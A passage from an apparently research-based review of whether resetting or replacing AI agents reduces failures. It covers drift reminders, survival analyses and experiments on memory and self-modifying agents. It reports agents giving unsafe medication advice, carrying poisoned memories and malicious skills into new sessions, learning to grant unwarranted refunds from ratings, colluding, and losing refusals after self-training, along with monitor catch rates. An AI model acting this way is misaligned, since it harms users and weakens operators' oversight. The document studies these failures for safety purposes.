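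Reminders help, but they rarely remove drift altogether. In tests by Dongre and colleagues, two reminders lowered the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an automated judge's score for how well the customers kept to their aim from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The fall for Llama-3.1-8B is doubtful because the fitted slope with reminders was −2.44, and a slope below −2 implies swings that grow with each turn instead of settling.

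Leins and colleagues ran a larger comparison with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, the models played students with moderate or severe ADHD. Four judge models, which did not see the character description, rated how strongly the symptoms showed in each stretch of conversation. Compared with no intervention, a two-sentence reminder reduced drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description reduced it by 35% to 38%. Instructions that a monitoring model wrote to correct specific behaviour reduced drift by 87%. This may overstate the effect, because the monitor used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success.

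The same study compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only when the system detected drift. It found no evidence that waiting for drift worked better. In maintenance, inspection usually works better than a fixed schedule, but here it was useful for identifying what to correct rather than when to correct it. Fixed-interval reminders are therefore a reasonable choice for an operator without a good drift monitor.

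One reminder may not last if the faulty text stays in the context. In a further experiment by Serval, irrelevant text before every record made Qwen3-8B lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When an outside program also supplied the correct number before every record, the model never lost count. When the model instead received a single correction after its first error, it again lost count in 15 runs. It returned to the right number for at least five steps in only eight of them, and four of those eight later failed again.

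Reminders can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model made an error in flagging repeats within 25 steps in every run. Without the reminders, it made no such errors over the same steps. Serval included only a few such runs, but the effect was large enough to justify testing a reminder before relying on it.

The most encouraging result for reminders comes from Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, where a single short exchange that restated the assistant's identity and demonstrated the right style of answer restored that style in nearly all the models they measured. The effect did not detectably fade over the periods tested. Tests with placebo exchanges suggest that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself rather than from what it restated.

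A reminder can correct only what its author knows to be wrong. Serval's program needed the right number, and Leins and colleagues' monitor needed the full description of the character. A reset also clears faults that nobody has noticed.

A reset discards useful context. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same coding task, those with the real session in their context used tools more accurately than those without it, which the researchers attribute to the information about the task. An operator who resets an agent halfway through a job would therefore want to give the new session a summary. Coding tools already summarise long contexts to save space, which is called compaction, but this did not reliably remove the persona shift in these sessions. A reset that begins with a summary could also fail to remove it, and none of these experiments compared such a reset with a reminder.

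## Survival analyses of AI failures

Most experiments on long conversations measure how badly a model behaves at each point, but applying the theory of replacement requires the hazard rate. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, estimates this rate directly, and several groups have applied it to language models since 2025.

### Hazards in turns, and records that stop early

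A conversation moves in turns, so its hazard is a plain probability. If the first failure comes at turn T, the discrete-time hazard is

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

This is the chance of failing at turn t, given survival up to then. The chance of getting through t turns without a failure is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

An analyst estimates the hazard at a given turn by dividing the number of conversations that first fail at that turn by the number that reached it without failing.

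Statisticians call a record censored if it stops before any failure, because the experiment ends or the user leaves. The analyst knows only that no failure had happened by the last turn. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn, 20 users then leave, and 7 of the remaining 70 conversations fail at the second turn. The hazard is 10% at both turns, so the chance of a failure within two turns is 19%. Counting the 20 departures as successes would give 17%, and discarding them would give 21%. The 19% estimate is valid only if users' reasons for leaving are unrelated to the risk of failure. If they leave because the replies are getting worse, the estimated hazard will be too low.

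### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the simplest model, a constant hazard. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR also timed people on the same tasks, and Ord used the minutes they took as the measure of age.

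Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR summarises each agent by its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard is constant, this horizon H works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

If an AI's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

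Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If an agent had a constant hazard, its risk of failure would not rise the longer it ran, so replacing it with a fresh one would not reduce that risk.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 6%, but it was above 20%.

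In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull model to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and was 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout a task but a similar k. Ord accepted the result the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, but Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

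Taken at face value, this counts against scheduled replacement. Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a k of 0.6. It completes 35% of two-hour tasks, so if it survives the first hour, it has a 70% chance of surviving the second. A fresh agent taking over at the halfway point would have only a 50% chance, and the two agents together would complete 25% of the tasks.

### Why the falling curve does not settle the matter

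That calculation treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task with another hour added. But the curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, rather than following an agent through a task. METR drew its tasks from three benchmarks whose tasks typically differ in length, so the short and long tasks are partly different kinds of work. Human minutes also do not measure an agent's age, because two tasks that each take a person an hour can need very different numbers of tokens from an agent.

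Differences in task difficulty can produce a falling hazard curve even if no agent becomes more reliable, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It will complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that an agent that has survived one hour has a 79% chance of surviving the next, compared with 45% for an agent just starting. But replacing the agent halfway through any of these tasks would make no difference. The same mixture effect makes a group of unequal machines appear to improve with age.

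The early part of the curve, which matters most for replacement, is also the least certain. According to Ord, METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The hazard falls over time in both curves, but they give different hazards at the start of a task. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a hazard of about 2.1 per hour one minute into the task. A log-logistic curve with the shape implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons gives about 1. The difference is larger for very reliable work. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and that the data do not favour either.

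Estimates for single models are noisy too. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low, human-like k. But its estimated k was similar to that of other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled".

Most importantly, a failure in these data is an uncompleted task, not misaligned behaviour, so the results are some evidence about when to hand over a piece of work but very little evidence about whether age makes an agent misaligned.

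Records of individual runs give a better idea of when things go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs from systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its origin. In the 88 runs from the main dataset, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Many of the faults were wrong decisions or invented facts that the agents then kept using.

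This finding is consistent with a hazard that is high at the start, but does not establish one. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they had no count of the runs that passed each point safely, and a hazard can't be calculated without that count. They also looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure, and the first of several possible faults tends to come in the first half of a run even if the hazard is constant. No human checked a sample of the annotations, although the annotated origins of failure were within one step of earlier human labels in 59% of the 88 runs compared.

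The same records show why an analyst has to define failure carefully. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A survival curve based on wrong answers would count these as agent failures.

### Conversations followed turn by turn

Other studies follow the same conversation from one turn to the next, so they measure time by the age of the session. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 exam-style questions. When a model answered correctly, they challenged it up to eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to a false claim of expertise. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations that survived all eight challenges as censored. The data covered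 36,951 turns.

For each turn, Li and colleagues measured how far the meaning of the user's message had moved from that of the previous one. A large jump sharply raised the hazard of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit rise in this measure multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. But cumulative drift, the running total of these jumps, appeared to be protective. In one set of statistical models, it was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that a model adapts to a conversation as it shifts. If so, a reset would discard that useful adaptation.

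There are reasons to doubt that cumulative drift protects conversations from failure. When Li and colleagues divided the conversations by risk, those in the top quarter for cumulative drift survived a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones lasted nearly eight. Both findings can be true, because the regression compares conversations with similar recent jumps and the simple division does not. But cumulative drift also grows with every turn. If an analyst adds it up only until the first failure, longer conversations will have more of it simply because of their length, and drift will look protective even if it has no effect.

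Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating over the eight rounds, which would be wear-out. Their main evidence is that models that allow for acceleration made better predictions in the later rounds. However, the eight challenges differ in kind, so a later round can be more dangerous because of what the user says in it. The pressure also comes from the user, who can repeat the challenge after a reset.

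Li and colleagues' most practical result is an inspection tool, a monitor built from one of their models that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. They tried it on 140 conversations they had set aside. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised one in 19% of those that didn't. About 87% of the flagged conversations therefore went on to fail, compared with 63% of all conversations. An operator with such a monitor could reset the conversations most at risk and leave the rest alone. However, they tested the monitor only on past records and did not try a reset or any other intervention.

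*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or end the run by eating its marshmallow. The team ran 84,540 trials with eight models, varying the character the agent played, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

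At the first step, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow. The paper gives the total as 17.6%, although its counts, 14,025 out of 84,540, come to 16.6%. Using the higher figure, the hazard over the remaining 19 steps averaged about 0.7% a step, so a fresh start carried as much risk as about nine later steps. The paper also reports that the median failure came at about step 17 among agents that failed, and that runs lasted 16.5 steps on average. Both can't be right, because most agents waited to the end, and an average that low would require most failures to come early.

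The pooled figures hide large differences between models:

| Shape of the hazard | Examples | What it would mean for a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Low and nearly flat | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | Little to gain or lose |
| High in the first two or three steps, then low | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Each reset brings back the risky steps |
| High at first, with a second rise at steps 14 to 19 | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small | A reset before step 14 might help, if the new start costs less than the late rise |

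The last of these is a small bathtub curve, the study's only clear sign of wear-out late in a run. But the prompt includes how many of the 20 minutes have passed, so the rise could be a response to that number rather than to the accumulated context. The groups are also not clear-cut, since the paper lists Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and as an early-spike model in another.

Much of the early spike came from the characters. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at any step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an older person multiplied them by 5.6. The spike largely disappeared when the team removed the characters. Pooling impatient and patient characters also makes the hazard fall over time, since the impatient ones leave first. An operator could therefore reduce this risk more by changing the instructions than by changing the session length. Whether eating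 the marshmallow is a failure is also debatable, because the rules allowed it at any time.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods to estimate how soon an agent first helps with an illicit task, but it measures time by an adversary's successive attempts, not by the age of a session.

### Safe first answers that do not last

The failures in *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) are closer to the kind that a safety rule is meant to prevent. Jamil and Schmitt used a language model to draft 500 conversations, then reviewed and corrected them with two physicians. In each conversation, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks which medicine to take. In two follow-up messages, the user pursues the same aim in another way, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe. All eight models received the same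 messages, regardless of how they replied.

An automated judge labelled each reply safe, unsafe or "leaky", meaning that the reply disclosed relevant information without recommending a treatment. Its labels matched the two physicians' labels for 94% of 1,200 sampled replies.

Of the 4,000 conversations, 2,915 began with a safe reply. The second reply was unsafe in 1,565 of these, a hazard of 54%. Of the 1,350 that remained, 224 had an unsafe third reply, a hazard of 17%. The counts that Jamil and Schmitt publish for each sequence of labels make it possible to work out the hazard for every model:

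| Model | First reply unsafe | Second reply unsafe, if the first was safe | Third reply unsafe, if the first was safe and the second was not unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 35% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 63% | 21% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 25% | 66% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | 67% | 38% |
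| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 89% | 66% |
| All eight | 26% | 54% | 17% |

For every model, the hazard rises at the second reply and falls at the third. It still falls if leaky replies count as failures, from 63% overall at the second reply to 22% at the third. Easier questions do not seem to explain the fall, because both follow-ups drew on the same seven types of question in broadly similar proportions.

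Selection explains at least part of the fall in the hazard. Grok and the two Claude models supplied 42% of the conversations that started safely but 61% of those still free of unsafe replies after the second turn. Differences between models cannot explain why the hazard also fell within each model, but differences among the 500 cases might. A model may resist follow-ups about some illnesses but not others, and the cases where it fails to resist leave the count first. The experiment therefore does not show that resisting one follow-up makes a model better at resisting the next.

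A reset replaces a surviving conversation with a new one, so their hazards should be compared. At the third reply, surviving conversations had a lower hazard than new conversations had at the first reply for five of the models, but a higher one for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This does not show that resets would make those three safer, because the follow-up messages differ from the first. A first message asks for medicine outright, whereas a follow-up may ask what treatment is "normally used" for a kidney infection. In a new session, that would look like an ordinary medical question, because the model would have no record of the user's plan, which is the main reason to refuse.

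### The hazard and the share that has failed

A falling hazard is compatible with the experiments in which replies became steadily less safe over conversations of up to 101 messages. The hazard measures only first failures among conversations that have not yet failed. The share of unsafe replies also includes those from conversations that failed earlier and have not recovered.

If failures persist, the share that has failed by turn t is 1 − S(t), which can never fall. Take a conversation with hazards of 30%, 10% and 5% at its first three turns:

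| Turn | Chance of a first failure | Share failed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |

By the third turn, the risk of failure in a conversation that has not yet failed has dropped to a sixth of its starting level, yet a bad reply in a randomly chosen conversation is more likely at that turn than at the first. Persistent failures and a falling hazard would together produce a steep decline in safety followed by a slow one.

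In Jamil and Schmitt's data, failures mostly persisted. Of the 2,122 unsafe third replies, 89% came in conversations that had already had an unsafe reply. But of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe again at the third and 156 were only leaky. Only 252 conversations became unsafe between those turns, so the unsafe share fell from 63% to 53%.

The right measure depends on whether anyone notices the failure. Suppose an operator is choosing between limits of one turn and three turns, given the hazards in the last table.

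If the operator notices each failure immediately and starts a new session, every session fails at most once. One-turn sessions have 30 failures per 100 turns. Three-turn sessions last 2.33 turns on average, because some end early, and 40% of them fail, or 17 failures per 100 turns. The longer limit has a much lower failure rate, as the theory predicts for a falling hazard.

If nobody notices, a failed session keeps producing bad replies until it reaches the limit. One-turn sessions still have 30 bad turns per 100, but three-turn sessions now have 36, the average of 30%, 37% and 40%. The shorter limit is better, although the hazards are the same. It causes more first failures but stops each one from continuing.

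This advantage disappears if the first failure does all the damage. Once a model has told a sick user which drug to take and how much, a safe reply at the next turn does not withdraw the advice. For this kind of harm, the hazard is more useful than the share that has failed, even when nobody notices the failure. The share matters more when the damage builds up, as when an agent works from a false belief for hours.

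The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied were closer to the unnoticed case. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response completely removed the error, usually because the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it. These figures overstate how often errors persist, because they exclude runs in which the agents caught a mistake and finished the job.

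A reset would often have failed to fix even these persistent errors. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, though they did not rerun any to check. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

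## Experiments on agents that keep memories or change themselves

Clearing a session removes whatever went wrong in its context, but many agents save part of each session for later. This memory grows even when the model's weights stay frozen, so it is the part of an AI system most like a component that wears out. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, tools or weights.

### How a memory carries a fault forward

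An agent with long-term memory saves what may matter later, often as a summary, alongside its older notes. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the notes that look relevant, usually by searching for text with a similar meaning, and uses them to answer or act. An error at any of these steps can carry over into a later, unrelated session.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of memory errors that occur without an attacker. In one, the error enters when an agent summarises two emails that mention severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. The summary turns these into a range for all European staff, and when a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000. In another, the error comes from retrieval. A diabetic patient asks a medical assistant about medication, and the assistant finds another diabetic patient's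 records and puts them in its reply.

Past successes can also mislead an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save actions that earned good feedback and look them up for similar tasks, even if the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. Once a fault is in memory, the agent may copy it into summaries and new notes, so deleting the original may not remove it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that poisoned content can spread this way and be hard to remove.

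### Facts that agents lose

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how an agent's memory declines. It covers six settings, such as a lifestyle assistant and a record of project decisions, with ten memory systems and six models. The team made more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. In the main runs, they planted facts about a user in the first eight sessions, such as a library membership number, and later added similar facts about other people. They asked the same questions at ten checkpoints and scored the answers against a key.

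The table shows the share of facts that agents answered correctly at session 8 and at session 50.

| What the agent keeps | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, in its context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Every exchange, which it searches | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| A notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
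| The latest session and a summary of older ones | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

Using a better model almost eliminated the decline when the model could read the full history or keep its own notes. It helped much less when the model saw only what a search retrieved, and not at all when the model had to keep condensing a summary to fit a word limit.

Zhu and colleagues divide the decline into four mechanisms:

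- **Compression:** rewriting drops details. In the summary system, 97% of the facts had disappeared from GPT-6 Luna's memory by session 50.
- **Interference:** the fact is still in the store, but similar entries crowd it out. This explains the whole decline in the search system, which never deletes anything.
- **Revision:** the agent gives an old value after the user has changed it. With GPT-6 Luna, a system called MemoryOS did this for 85% of changed items, compared with 6% for the notebook.
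- **Maintenance:** an operator changes part of the system, and the memory loses facts that it would otherwise have kept.

To measure maintenance, the team replaced the model that writes the memory, but not the one that reads it, at session 30 and compared the result with an identical run without the swap. When GPT-4o mini took over GPT-6 Luna's notebook, the share of stored facts lost by session 50 rose by 18 percentage points. The opposite swap reduced the loss by 21 points. But switching to a newer model did not always help. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary that Haiku 4.5 had maintained, the loss rose by 64 points, because Haiku 5.5 condenses more aggressively. In search-based stores, swaps changed the loss by three points at most. Retiring a model on schedule could therefore damage the memory it leaves behind, depending on how much of that memory its successor rewrites.

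In one case study, a user mentioned in session 4 being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. In GPT-6 Luna's summary, this line moved steadily towards the end as the summary grew. Between sessions 30 and 35, the summary exceeded its word limit and the program cut off the end, including the line about the brand. GPT-4o mini's notebook still contained the name at session 12 but described it as a shop, so the agent named a neighbour's favourite brand instead. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

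The average curve can therefore decline smoothly while individual facts disappear at particular rewrites. The number of rewrites and competing entries is probably a better measure of a memory's age than the number of sessions. The main runs packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50 sessions, so a real memory might decline more slowly.

### When a lost fact becomes a safety failure

AgingBench measures lost and outdated facts, which are not misaligned behaviour. An agent that forgets a skincare brand still has the goal its user gave it. Forgetting becomes dangerous when the lost fact is a restriction, such as an allergy, a spending limit or an instruction never to give a former partner the user's address.

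Forgetting a prohibition is worse than forgetting a permission, because the agent may take the forbidden action rather than just ask an unnecessary question. Interference could lead it to apply a colleague's permission to the user, and a revision error could revive a permission that the user had withdrawn. Zhu and colleagues did not test such cases, but their results suggest that agents would often fail to check. When they turned questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

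A memory reset would make this problem worse because it deletes every restriction at once. Operators could instead keep restrictions in fixed instructions that the agent reads in every session and cannot edit. They could also regularly test whether the agent still remembers its restrictions, which would catch a lost one before it mattered. The tests would need to include realistic tasks as well as direct questions.

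### Safety as the memory grows

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured whether a growing memory makes unsafe replies more common. They first ran an email agent with memory on the real mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's total violations rose over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. An operator reading a deployment log could likewise mistake the effect of changing inputs for an effect of memory.

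To separate the two causes, they froze a copy of the memory every 200 interactions and sent each copy the same 40 requests, without saving anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent was unsafe with its memory, safe without it, and used unsafe content that they could trace to the memory. This comes close to measuring a hazard rate at each age of the memory.

The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, it reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material. These rates are far above what users would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. The rate also rose on randomly chosen requests, but it was lower. Shuffling the interactions left most of the increase in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than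 its order.

The system with only short-term memory did not follow this pattern, and its rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Such a memory favours recent material and drops old entries, which amounts to a term limit on each entry. This result is some of the best experimental support for any kind of term limit in AI. But the same rule would discard a prohibition that the user stated once, months earlier, so it is safe only if restrictions are stored separately.

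The team also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each agent had saved a note describing a routine task, and following it carelessly would expose passwords. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes around the note. The violation rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, even though the unsafe note stayed the same. With only 20 tasks per combination, the exact rates are uncertain. A reset would remove the note and the material around it, but deleting only old entries might leave the note in place if it was recent.

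Inspection looks promising here because the risky material has to enter the context before it can do harm. A monitor that examined the retrieved notes before the agent replied caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the two office simulations. Judging from its overall scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if the agent responds to a warning by answering once without memory, since the operator would not have to delete anything.

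### Learning the wrong lesson from success

A memory can also change which requests an agent carries out. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

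| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of the cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The weights were the same in both tests, so clearing the strategies would restore the original behaviour. However, the tests only compared added text with no added text, so they cannot separate the effect of these particular strategies from that of any long coding text in the context, which can change a model's behaviour by itself.

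A second experiment tested whether agents would copy whatever had earned good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the history against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without that history.

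The team also followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring good ratings. Each test had only ten requests, so the size of the change is a rough estimate, but the logs link the change to a particular event rather than to gradual wear.

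This fits the two-stage model of hidden faults, in which risk rises with age and a scheduled reset removes even an unnoticed fault. But the agent could relearn the lesson if customers kept rewarding refunds, so the operator would also need to change the feedback.

A simpler repair partly worked. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, while the rate of harmful results fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 cases about ratings, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

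In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026, first released in October 2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues studied how quickly feedback can override earlier training. They trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, with the training methods DPO and GRPO. Tool use carried a larger penalty than reasoning without the tool, so the model scored higher by skipping it on easy problems, where it was usually unnecessary. The researchers put up to five experiences with easy problems like these in the context and then gave the model hard problems.

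| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after 0 → 5 easy ones | Correct answers on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |

The models carried a sensible habit from easy problems over to hard ones. This is closer to bad judgement than to a new goal, but a little experience was enough to undo the effect of the training. The weights did not change after training, so clearing the history would restore the tool use.

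In another test, eight agents played three rounds of a game in which they could collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough agents joined them and lost 20% otherwise, and all agents saw the results. When four colluders were enough, extra training lowered the initial collusion rate from 77% to 57% with DPO and 36% with GRPO, but more agents joined after collusion succeeded. In one GRPO run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost zero.

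In the version of the game where collusion is easy, clearing the shared history would return the group to its lower starting rate of collusion. In the version where it is hard, the agents have already learned that collusion fails, so a reset would lead them to try it again. Clearing only one agent's memory would achieve little in either version if that agent could still read the group's history.

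Training held up better in a third test, in which two sides negotiated over a number for six rounds. Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its assigned side usually kept doing so, while untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly gave way. Feedback therefore does not always override earlier training, at least over so few rounds.

### Saved skills and selective cleaning

Some agents save procedures, called skills, and reuse them in later sessions. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator clears everything except the skill library. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. When somebody asks for the standard set-up in a new session, the agent installs the same script.

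The team gave agents nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, let them update their skills as they worked, and then gave them three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them carried harm into the new session. Resetting the session did not affect those skills. Emptying the skill library would remove the harm, because tests showed that agents without saved skills handled the harmless tasks safely. But it would also remove the benefit of learning, which made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations.

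Selective cleaning kept much more of the usefulness. The team's method, SafeEvolve, uses one component to mark unsafe passages in each new skill and another to delete or narrow them. It also ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires any that repeatedly lead to harm. In tests on one agent, OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The cleaning sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so the team built a gentler version that tests each repaired skill before accepting it. This version cut harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the level without cleaning.

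The study used malicious tasks by design, so it cannot show how often harmless use has the same effect. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an attacker. The agents acted as personal assistants and could change their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. For each agent, the researchers ran a matching one that could not change itself.

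The researchers searched for safety tests that the self-changing agents would fail and the matching agents would pass, revising each task up to five times. Across all the tasks they tried, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the matching agents failed 833 (24%). Self-change made failures more common, but most of them would probably have happened anyway. In the 720 selected tests, the self-changing agents failed 316 and the matching agents failed none, but this comparison is less fair because the tests were chosen for that outcome. The changes also raised task completion in those tests from 36% to 47%.

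The study compares agents before and after a few updates, so it cannot show whether risk keeps rising with further updates. The failures it describes come from particular changes, such as a tool one agent wrote that hid private details only if the user asked it to. A scheduled reset would remove such a tool, but so would restoring an earlier version of the agent's files.

Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when it calls a faulty tool. An inspector therefore has to examine the tools themselves. That is easier if the agent saves little and the operator can read and withdraw whatever it saves.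 *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends this as the default for all persistent memory.

### Agents that retrain themselves

Changes to the weights survive both session and memory resets. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Every model did worse on standard safety tests after this training, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A separate agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

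The team trained two models with seven billion parameters for 200 steps and tested them every ten. The share of safe answers trended gradually downwards, and no single event like the refund explained the decline. Of all the results on self-changing agents, this one looks most like wear-out. However, the models were small, and one started from a base model, which its developer had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. A frontier model with more thorough safety training might decline at a different rate.

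The team tried to repair one of the models with additional safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75% but did not restore the original level. Returning to a saved copy of the weights would restore it completely, but the model would lose everything it had learned since the copy was made. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators record every change an agent makes to itself, keep versions they have verified as safe, and test that they can return to them.

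Inspection can miss a slow decline if it compares each version only with the previous one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how every generation can pass its safety check while the series gradually moves outside safe limits. If a check allows a loss of one percentage point per update, 20 updates can add up to a 20-point loss without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the loss.

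An operator could also return to the original weights after a fixed number of updates, which would be a true term limit on learning. But in Shao and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary safety test every ten steps detected the decline, so stopping when the score fell could have preserved more useful learning than a fixed limit.

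## Evidence on attackers and a changing world

The risk from a frozen model could still rise with calendar time, as attackers study it and its training data becomes outdated. Measurements for AI models are scarce, but security researchers have long studied whether ordinary software becomes easier or harder to attack as it ages, and they have found evidence of both.

### The honeymoon after a release

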